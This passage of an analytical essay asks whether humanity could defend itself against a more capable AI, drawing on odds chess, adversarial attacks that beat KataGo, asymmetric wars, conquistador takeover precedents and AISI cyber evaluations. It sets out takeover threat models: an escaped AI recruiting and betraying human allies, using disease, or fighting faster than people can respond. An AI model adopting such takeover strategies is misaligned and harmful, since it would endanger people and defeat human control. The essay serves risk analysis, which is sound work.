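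Xiong credited the practice he got from playing many even faster games against the queen-odds bot. A group defending itself against a new kind of enemy may not be able to lose dozens of times while it learns. But Xiong had to win more games than he lost, which is harder than holding on, and a weaker group that only wants to keep what it has might be satisfied with a draw. Several players found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would accept a draw by repetition while still far behind. At rook odds in Jerusalem, the humans avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games, though Leela won the other 18 (58%).

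### Why time to think matters

At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, a difference of almost 600 points. Leela moved quickly in both, so its own play explains little of the difference. Its human opponents played much better when they had time to think.

A simple calculation shows why a few seconds can matter so much. Games that Leela lost at queen-for-knight odds lasted more than 70 moves on average. Suppose a player who starts with a winning position loses it only by making a serious mistake, and has the same chance e of making one on every move. The chance of getting through 70 moves without one is

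(1 − e)^70

With e at 2%, the player survives 24% of the time. At 1% it's 50%, and at 0.5% it's 70%. One extra second per move adds 70 seconds to a 3-minute game, which is almost 40% more time. In the challenge, that cost Leela more than 100 rating points. (Real games are messier. A player may survive one mistake and then lose through several small ones, and mistakes come more often when the clock is nearly out.)

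The bots complicate positions and prolong the game so that the human has many chances to make mistakes. More time helps the human check for traps and find safe ways to trade pieces. Kaufman, who was 78 at the time, generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz but generally wins with more time. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he expects any bot's performance to drop by several hundred points in games with long time limits.

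Taking turns in chess helps the slower player, because the opponent has to wait for each move. In a war, an AI that thought much faster than people wouldn't have to wait, and it could act many times before they had agreed on a first response. Blitz results may therefore be the better guide to an open fight. Slow games are a better guide to decisions people can make in advance, because they can spend years checking a fortification or planning how to shut down a data centre before any attack begins.

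### Why the material needed has risen

Early in the project, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the bots' performance at about 1800 at queen odds and 2250 at queen-for-knight odds, on Lichess's rating scale. By March 2026, the queen-for-knight bot performed at about 2860 on the same site. Part of that rise of about 600 points comes from a difference in speed, since the earlier figures were for slower games. But the score against Lenderman, at the same speed and handicap as Komodo Dragon's matches, shows that much of the improvement is real.

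The pieces and the rules stayed the same, but the engines got better at using their skill when they were behind. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, one point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points at these handicaps, so the 150 points from the new search method alone were worth about two pawns. A player for whom an extra rook was just enough against the old bot would have needed a rook and about two pawns against the new one.

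Titotal's measurements were correct for Stockfish but badly underestimated what an engine could do without a queen. At his level, he could expect to lose almost every fast game to the queen-odds bot. An outmatched group that tested its defences against today's AI systems could make the same mistake, because later systems might be able to do more with the same resources.

His more general claim has held up better. Skill hasn't made material irrelevant, and a strong grandmaster with an extra rook and plenty of time should still beat the best odds bot. The bots also had the unusual advantage of hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of the opponents they would face. An AI could learn a great deal about human mistakes from human writing and recordings, but it would have much less to practise on for a war against all of humanity, because no such war has ever happened.

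### Positions that skill can't break

In a chess fortress, the side with fewer pieces arranges them so that the other side can't make progress, however skilled it is. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White's extra rooks can't do anything and Black just moves his king back and forth. Beginners can see that it's a draw, but Stockfish, like Leela, does not. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

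A fortress in chess corresponds to the case in the invasion model where the defender has covered every point and no attacker, however large, can win. Such positions are encouraging, but they are rare, and a player must first reach one against an opponent who is better at almost everything else. The post's own lesson is pessimistic, namely that an AI could have silly blind spots and still defeat people overall, as Stockfish does.

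Fortresses in chess also depend on fixed rules. Neither player can add new pieces or change how the existing ones move. In a small enough game, greater intelligence gives no advantage against someone who knows how to play. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses, for example, can draw against any opponent. Chess has far more possible positions, and the real world allows a still wider range of possible actions, so a given advantage in intelligence should be worth more material in a war than in chess, though odds games can't show how much more.

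Games such as chess also fix both sides' resources in advance, so a player can't make more knights. This removes the choice behind the paradox of power, in which the poorer side catches up by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer and two other economists, Yvonne Durham and Vernon Smith, tested the theory in the laboratory, where people can make that kind of choice for money. But people who lose in such experiments just go home with a little less money, so even a perfect match with the theory would be weak evidence about a group whose survival was at stake.

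### Weak programs that beat a superhuman Go engine

In odds chess, the weaker player can win because they start with more pieces. Experiments with the board game Go show that a weaker player can also win from an equal start, by finding one weakness in the stronger player's play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. Engines like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo. The researchers let it use that copy to predict KataGo's moves, without giving it access to the network's internals.

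Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

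Researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring by surrounding it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72%. Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three can't be ranked in a single order of skill.

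People could use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate rose again, to 47%, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

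Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for much longer by then. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the design of the network was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

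| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first of these adversaries used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The others all used some kind of ring. Humans find the different kinds about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on one kind didn't carry over well to the next.

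The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of the time won only 4% when the defended KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In the arms race, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But the defender had to stop attacks nobody had found yet, while an attacker needed only one that worked. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the system it beat.

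Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might make a Go engine fully secure, like the program in the software model that has no flaws left. None of their defences achieved this, even though Go is one of the easiest settings in which to try. The rules never change, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo already plays far better than any human.

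People looking for a similar flaw in a hostile AI might not have the advantages the Go researchers had. The researchers could play as often as they liked against a copy of their opponent that never learned from its losses. Developers have copies of their own AI systems, so they could search for weaknesses before anything went wrong. But once a system had escaped and could change itself, the copies would be less and less like it. Finding the flaw in KataGo also took a lot of computing power. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the flaw.

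The same experiments also suggest a risk in relying on AI for defence. If people used AI systems to guard their networks or weapons, those systems could have flaws as strange as KataGo's, and a more intelligent rival would be better than people at finding them. People also have weaknesses, and they can't quickly retrain themselves. The Go results show that a highly skilled player can still have weaknesses, but they don't show that the weaker side will find its opponent's weaknesses first.

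## The historical record of wars and conquests between unequal sides

Wars have higher stakes than board games, and people have often fought much stronger enemies for their land, their independence or their lives. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) collected the asymmetric conflicts since 1800, in which one side had far greater material power than the other. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

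In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying the population ratio by the troop ratio and halving the result gives the United States an advantage of about 50 to 1. A war can qualify as unequal with a much smaller gap. A country with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times as many troops has about five times its enemy's power by this measure.

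Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, brings the count up to 2003. Stronger sides won 71.5% of 200 wars, but the weaker side did better in each half-century than in the one before:

| Period | Weaker side's share of victories |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% |

The last figure represents 22 of 43 wars, so coding a few of them differently would change it a lot. The article also counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as failures for the stronger side, so some of the weaker side's "victories" are wars that nobody won. That coding suits the hopeful argument, in which the defender needs only a draw.

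The article's measure of strength leaves out weapons and skill. China had more people and more soldiers than Britain and France in the Second Opium War of 1856–60, so the article's case list counts their victory as a win for the weaker side. It counts Japan's victories over China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05 the same way. These wars are evidence against the hopeful argument, because the side with better organisation or better weapons beat the larger side. People facing a more capable AI could be in China's position.

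### Whether strategy explains the weaker side's victories

Arreguín-Toft thinks the outcome depends mostly on how the two sides' strategies interact. The stronger side can attack the enemy's armed forces directly or use what he calls barbarism, mainly deliberate harm to civilians. The weaker side can defend directly by meeting the invading army, or it can fight as guerrillas, avoiding big battles and wearing the invader down. He calls barbarism and guerrilla warfare indirect because they mostly aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight, whereas direct strategies aim to destroy its ability to fight.

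The stronger side should win quickly if both sides use direct strategies or both use indirect ones, because nothing offsets its advantage. If one side is direct and the other indirect, the war drags on and the stronger side tends to give up. The figures fit this fairly well. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars with matching strategies, while weaker sides won 63% of the wars with mismatched ones. The mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others.

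However, this explains only a minority of the weaker side's successes. By the article's own case list, 22 wars had mismatched strategies, and the weaker side avoided defeat in 14 of them. It avoided defeat in another 35 wars with matching strategies, where it should have lost. Two of those are Algeria's war of independence from France and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. (The article's text says that the US war in Vietnam was mismatched on balance, but the case list has it as matching.)

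Strategy doesn't explain much of the trend either. Mismatched wars rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. If the weaker side had always won 24% of matching wars and 63% of mismatched ones, that increase would have raised its overall share of wins from about 26% to about 33%. Its share actually rose from 12% to 51%, so most of the rise must have some other cause. Arreguín-Toft considers several in his book, including the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and the decline of authoritarian great powers, which may have been more willing to accept casualties.

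Guerrilla warfare is also a poor way to hold territory. Guerrillas can't stay and defend one place, so they leave their farms, towns and families under the invader's control. The hopeful argument depends on a defence that inflicts heavy losses on anyone who tries to take the territory. That usually means a direct defence, which in Arreguín-Toft's account loses to a direct attack.

He adds that guerrillas depend on the invader's restraint. In 1900, after the British captured the first Boer capital in South Africa, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Their faith in British civility tipped the decision towards fighting on as guerrillas. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where up to 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost.

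Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide. From 1830, the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, held off the Russian Empire from mountain fortresses behind the beech forests of Chechnya. Russian columns couldn't get through the forests without heavy losses, so the Russians cut the forests down, which took until 1859. They could then bring up artillery heavy enough to destroy the fortresses, and resistance soon collapsed.

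### Whether a rival that doesn't tire would go home

Andrew Mack, another political scientist, gave a different explanation in his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. The stronger side cares less about winning because, unlike the weaker side, it is not fighting for its survival. As the war drags on, voters or rival politicians lose patience and force the government to withdraw, even if its army is undefeated.

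Vietnam fits this pattern well. Arreguín-Toft agrees that US forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969 and that American public opinion ended the war. He also records that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in 1967 that breaking North Vietnam's will would have meant something close to genocide. France had a similar experience in Algeria, where it used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the torture became public, opposition to the war grew in France, which gave up its claim to Algeria within about four years.

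Arreguín-Toft has three objections to Mack's theory. First, strong states often care a great deal about distant wars. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics partly because it thought holding the Cape was essential to protecting India. Second, the theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars end in weeks, before anyone has time to lose patience. Third, it predicts no trend over time, since unequal power should have led to unequal stakes in 1820 as much as in 1970.

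Adam Cianciara's *How the Strong Lose Wars* (Central European Journal of International and Security Studies, 2012) adds the example of Georgia, which had far more at stake than Russia in 2008 and still lost within days. Cianciara thinks the outcome depends on the stronger side's goal. The stronger side tends to win if it wants the weaker side to do something specific, such as leave Kosovo, and tends to lose if it wants to transform the weaker side's political or social system.

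Cianciara's test covers just seven wars from 1990 to 2008, too few to show much. In five of them the stronger side had a limited goal. The stronger side won three of these, and the other two, Turkish campaigns against Kurdish fighters in Iraq, ended in stalemate. The two wars with transformative goals, in Afghanistan and Iraq, were unresolved when he wrote. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 fits his theory. He also mentions successful transformations, such as those of Germany and Japan after 1945.

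The distinction still helps in thinking about AI. A ruler who wants people to obey new institutions needs at least some cooperation from them, which they can refuse, but a rival who only wants their land or their power stations doesn't need any.

Whether a rival goes home also depends on how much the war costs it and how quickly it expects to win. Suppose that each year of fighting costs the stronger side k and gives it a chance q of winning for good. It will need 1/q years on average, so the whole war will cost k/q on average, and fighting on is worthwhile only if

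V > k/q

Suppose winning is worth V = 100 to the stronger side, and its chance of winning in each year of fighting is q = 10%, so winning takes ten years on average. If each year costs 12, winning will cost 120 on average, which is more than it is worth, and the stronger side should withdraw. If each year costs 3, winning will cost 30 on average, and it should keep fighting.

Much of k in Mack's examples comes from dead soldiers, higher taxes and angry voters. An AI that fought with machines would have none of these, though it would still lose the machines and their other uses. It might therefore give up on a territory that took many resources to capture and was worth little, but that calculation would change as machines got cheaper. The AI could also raise q by learning during the war, as the Russians did in Chechnya.

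The record of big powers losing small wars gives people only limited reassurance. Most of the famous cases depended on the stronger side's public getting tired of the war, on limits to how much harm that side was willing to do, or on both. A misaligned AI might have no public that could tire of a war and no limits on the harm it was willing to do.

### Wars that never started

Arreguín-Toft's data include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so they leave out weak states that surrendered without a fight and those whose defences deterred an attack altogether. Both omissions matter because the argument that a weaker party can keep control is mainly about attacks that never happen.

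Suppose that strong states threaten 100 weak ones. Sixty submit at once, 20 are so hard to attack that nobody tries, and the other 20 fight and win half the time. Weak states would win 50% of the wars, although only 30 of the 100 kept their independence. Now suppose that 20 submit, 60 deter an attack, and the other 20 again fight and win half the time. Weak states would still win 50% of the wars, although 70 kept their independence.

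Changes in which wars were fought could also explain part of the trend. Weak states presumably fight more often when they think they have a chance, and strong states when they expect to win easily. In the nineteenth century, European armies attacked many societies that had few modern weapons. If governments later stopped starting such easily won wars of conquest, the weaker side would win a larger share of the remaining wars, even if weak states had become no better at defending themselves.

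### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

Arreguín-Toft's measure counts people and soldiers, so it can't show what happens when a small force has a large advantage in knowledge or technology. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, looks at three cases where an advantage of this kind may have mattered a great deal. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks these conquests show that a tiny group with a modest lead in technology, cunning and experience can defeat a society thousands of times its size. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing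 about AI, but in his later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he said that further reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

Native allies made up for Cortés's small number of Spanish troops in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. Kokotajlo's post gives him about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so Spaniards were only about 1% of the army that won. The allies came from city-states that already resented Aztec rule, and Cortés had led them in a general uprising. Afterwards, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

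Disease was the other great help to the Spanish. Smallpox killed a large share of the Aztec population, including many commanders, while most Spaniards had some immunity. In Peru, an epidemic (probably also smallpox) had killed the emperor and much of his court before Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The survivors fought a civil war over the succession, and Pizarro captured the winner.

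Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso in the Indian Ocean. He also argues that even if disease made the Aztecs and Incas 90% weaker, the Spanish still beat an enemy that was a thousand times their size rather than ten thousand times. But in this second argument, he assumes that a society that loses 90% of its people loses only 90% of its strength. It may lose far more, because the survivors are hungry, sick and leaderless and can no longer organise an army.

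The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks technology was a minor factor in Europe's early expansion overseas. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the new weapons, tactics and armies that historians associate with Europe's rise were absent from its early expeditions. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states they met. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, European trading rights in Asia largely depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughal and Chinese emperors. When European states did send large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire, they lost more often than they won. The reviewer accepts that technology was decisive from 1800 to 1950.

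If Sharman is right, a modest technical lead isn't enough to conquer a healthy and united society, and Kokotajlo's cases show less than he claims. This is reassuring only if people stay healthy and united. An AI could look for human allies as Cortés did, promise them protection or a share of the gains, and break the agreement later. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to hate their Aztec neighbours and weren't foolish to join Cortés against them, but they too ended up under Spanish rule. Disease would be an even more one-sided weapon for an AI than it was for the Spanish, since no human disease can infect an AI, though a pandemic would also hurt an AI that still needed people to run its power stations.

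### Defenders who held out for a time

The Mapuche of southern Chile rose against the Spanish in 1598 and drove them out of nearly all their settlements south of the Biobío River. In 1641 Spain recognised the river as a frontier. The Mapuche kept most of their land until the Chilean army occupied it in campaigns between 1861 and 1883.

The Mapuche came about as close as any weaker party in history to keeping control through defence and deterrence. Spain left most of their land alone for two centuries because they made it hard to conquer and Spain had much richer possessions elsewhere, including the silver mines of Peru and Mexico. Chile later conquered the land. It had become more valuable as Chile's population and farming grew, and modern rifles, railways and the telegraph had made it easier to take.

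Ethiopia kept Italy out for about 40 years. In 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army with plenty of modern rifles destroyed a much smaller Italian force, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Italy was stronger overall, but it couldn't bring most of its strength to East Africa. In October 1935 it invaded again with a much larger army, aircraft and poison gas, and it took the capital the following May. Arreguín-Toft codes the two sides' strategies as matching in both wars, so his theory can't explain why the results differed. A much simpler explanation is that Italy could bring more resources and more powerful weapons to the second war. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941 with the help of British forces, who were fighting Italy in the Second World War.

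Several other victories of weaker sides in the data were also temporary:

| Defender and rival | Defender's success | Later defeat | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux and the United States | 1865–68 | 1876–77 | 8 years |
| Boers and Britain | 1880–81 | 1899–1902 | About 18 years |
| Ethiopia and Italy | 1895–96 | 1935–36 | 39 years |
| Chechnya and Russia | 1994–96 | 1999–2003 | 3 years |

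Under the attack rule, a defence can fail because p rises, C falls or V rises. Italy's second invasion is mostly an example of the first two. For the Sioux and the Boers, V rose because prospectors found gold on their land between the two wars. A group defending its land against an AI would have the same problem if the AI discovered a new use for something it had ignored.

Many weaker sides, including Greece, Ireland, Algeria and Vietnam, stayed independent of the powers they had fought. Even temporary successes were worth having, since they let generations of Mapuche live on their own land. But how long the defenders kept control depended on how quickly their rivals' strength and interests changed. Italy took a generation to build the army it sent to Ethiopia in 1935, and an AI that could design and build weapons much faster would presumably give its opponents less time.

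Weak states have been safer since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the states that have disappeared since 1816. Before 1945, states often disappeared because another state took them over by force. Afterwards this became very rare. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported after the Second World War.

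Many of these states couldn't have defended themselves alone. Iraq conquered Kuwait within days in 1990, and Kuwait exists today because a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out the following year. Arreguín-Toft lists both wars as victories for the stronger side. So the survival of small states since 1945 is good evidence that a weak party can be safe when stronger ones protect it, but much weaker evidence that it can deter attacks by itself. If AI systems became stronger than all the world's governments together, no human power could intervene as the United States did in Kuwait, though other AIs might if they had some reason to.

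### Whether attack has become easier over the centuries

The historical cases would be a better guide to the future if new technology usually helped attackers and defenders about equally. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that it does. He cites a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013, which varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. Tanks and aircraft replaced swords and horses, yet the death rate in the 1940s was within the range of earlier peaks, or not far above it. He also notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that the balance rarely changes because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, so a technology that makes attack easier creates problems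 for its owner too.

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that deaths in war don't measure the offence–defence balance. The balance is specific to a pair of opponents and a territory. Easier defence can also mean longer wars with more deaths, as in the First World War. The model by Bressler and colleagues also predicts the heaviest fighting when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, so a low death rate could result from a large advantage for either.

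O'Keefe suggests looking instead at who controls territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1%. This concentration of territory is consistent with a long-run advantage for attackers, but it is weak evidence too, because states can also grow by settling empty land, merging or getting better at governing large areas.

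He also thinks that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600. One reader offers another explanation, that wars have become larger and more synchronised. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a reason to expect some stability. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would be willing to spend up to $10 billion on a way to stop them. The more a new weapon puts at risk, the more it is worth spending on defence against it. This argument is good when a defence exists and the defender has enough time and money to get it. The Aztecs could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because none existed.

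Historians of war mostly describe the balance between attack and defence as shifting over time. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, says the shift is constant and driven by social and economic changes as well as technology, and expects the next one to favour defence. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds a large shift in Europe around the French Revolution. He judges the balance by wars between roughly equal opponents. From 1648 to 1789 these tended to last for years and wear both armies down, which suggests that defence had the advantage. From 1815 to 1914 they were mostly short, with decisive battles, which suggests that the advantage had moved to attack.

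Surprisingly, Europe had fewer wars in the second period. Fearon argues that this is because wars are more likely to end in total victory or total defeat when attack is easy. A ruler who started such a war could lose his throne, whereas an eighteenth-century king could fight over border provinces in relative safety. But a rival that was almost certain to win would have little to fear from a decisive war, so easy attack would make an outmatched group less safe.

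Fearon also warns against confusing the offence–defence balance with the balance of power. When German tanks broke through quickly in 1940, Germany had a lead over its enemies in using a new weapon. That lead made Germany stronger without necessarily making attack easier for everyone, although people often conclude from the breakthrough that tanks favoured attack. When both sides in Cold War Europe had tanks and knew how to use them, many analysts thought defence had the advantage.

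This distinction weakens Tabarrok's argument as a reason for optimism about AI. Even if every technology eventually helps both sides equally, one side may have it first. O'Keefe similarly argues that a temporary advantage is enough if the winner uses it to remove the loser for good. He adds that an AI may not need to defend itself against its own weapons. A state that invents a poison gas has to worry about its enemies copying it, but an AI that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable without doing itself much harm.

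Seeing such an advantage coming would help, but past attempts to forecast changes in the offence–defence balance have often failed, according to War on the Rocks. Those forecasts were about weapons that people had designed, and predicting what a more intelligent rival will invent is presumably harder.

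## Evidence from AI systems used in cyber attack and defence

Cyber conflict is the one field where people can already watch AI systems attack and defend. An AI can break into a computer network without a body or a weapons factory. Testers can also repeat the same attack on a rebuilt test network to measure how often it succeeds, which nobody can do with a military invasion.

The results don't apply directly to the defence of land, because software can be copied. Attacking a hundred towns at once takes a hundred armies, but an attacker with an AI that can break into networks needs only enough computing power to run a hundred copies, which may be cheap. In a British test from December 2026, the median successful attack used $168 of computing. If that were the attacker's only cost, the rule p × V > C implies that an attack with a 1% chance of success would pay against any target worth more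 than $16,800. The attacker also loses no soldiers when an attack fails, so repeated defeats don't wear the attacker down.

Copying helps defenders too, in ways that aren't possible when defending a city. One repair to a program protects every machine that installs it, and defenders can disconnect a captured machine and restore it from a backup.

The other big difference is speed. An invading army usually takes days or weeks to gather and move, while a cyber attack can be over before the people responsible for the network have met to discuss it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale.

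### How quickly AI attacks have improved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

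AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to say much about the difference, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each run would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

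Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and each attack started with the attacker already inside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI measures the trend by estimating the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is growth by a factor of almost 6 a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

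AISI's estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. Data on general software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, give a similar figure of 4.2 months. But the test is too easy for the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

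These doubling times also can't be used directly in a contest success function. A model that can do tasks six times as long isn't necessarily six times as strong an attacker. One missing skill may still stop it from finishing an attack, or the extra length may be just enough to let it finish one, in which case its chance of success could jump from almost nothing to almost certain.

Something like that jump happened on AISI's next network. Zero Energy had much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders had not planted any route in for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed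 run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

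The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login details. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models could probably do more than the test revealed. That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, but the results don't give a minimum for how often the models would beat a network with people defending it.

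Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautions that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British ones without human help.

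Tests on real products suggest that some targets are still out of reach. The security company Irregular has a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

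GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. This fits the view that a good enough defence can hold against an attacker who beats ordinary defences. However, the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for an AI, since the older model did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. AISI's experience with Zero Energy is also a reason not to count on the Elite challenges staying unsolved for long.

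### What a lead of a few months gives defenders

Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, change and run. The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

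Other measurements roughly agree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, 6 to 7 months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint UK-US study, found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, was well below the best closed ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives its score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. However, the difference in scores doesn't measure how many months behind Kimi K3 is, and a model that is far behind on one test can catch up quickly when progress is this fast.

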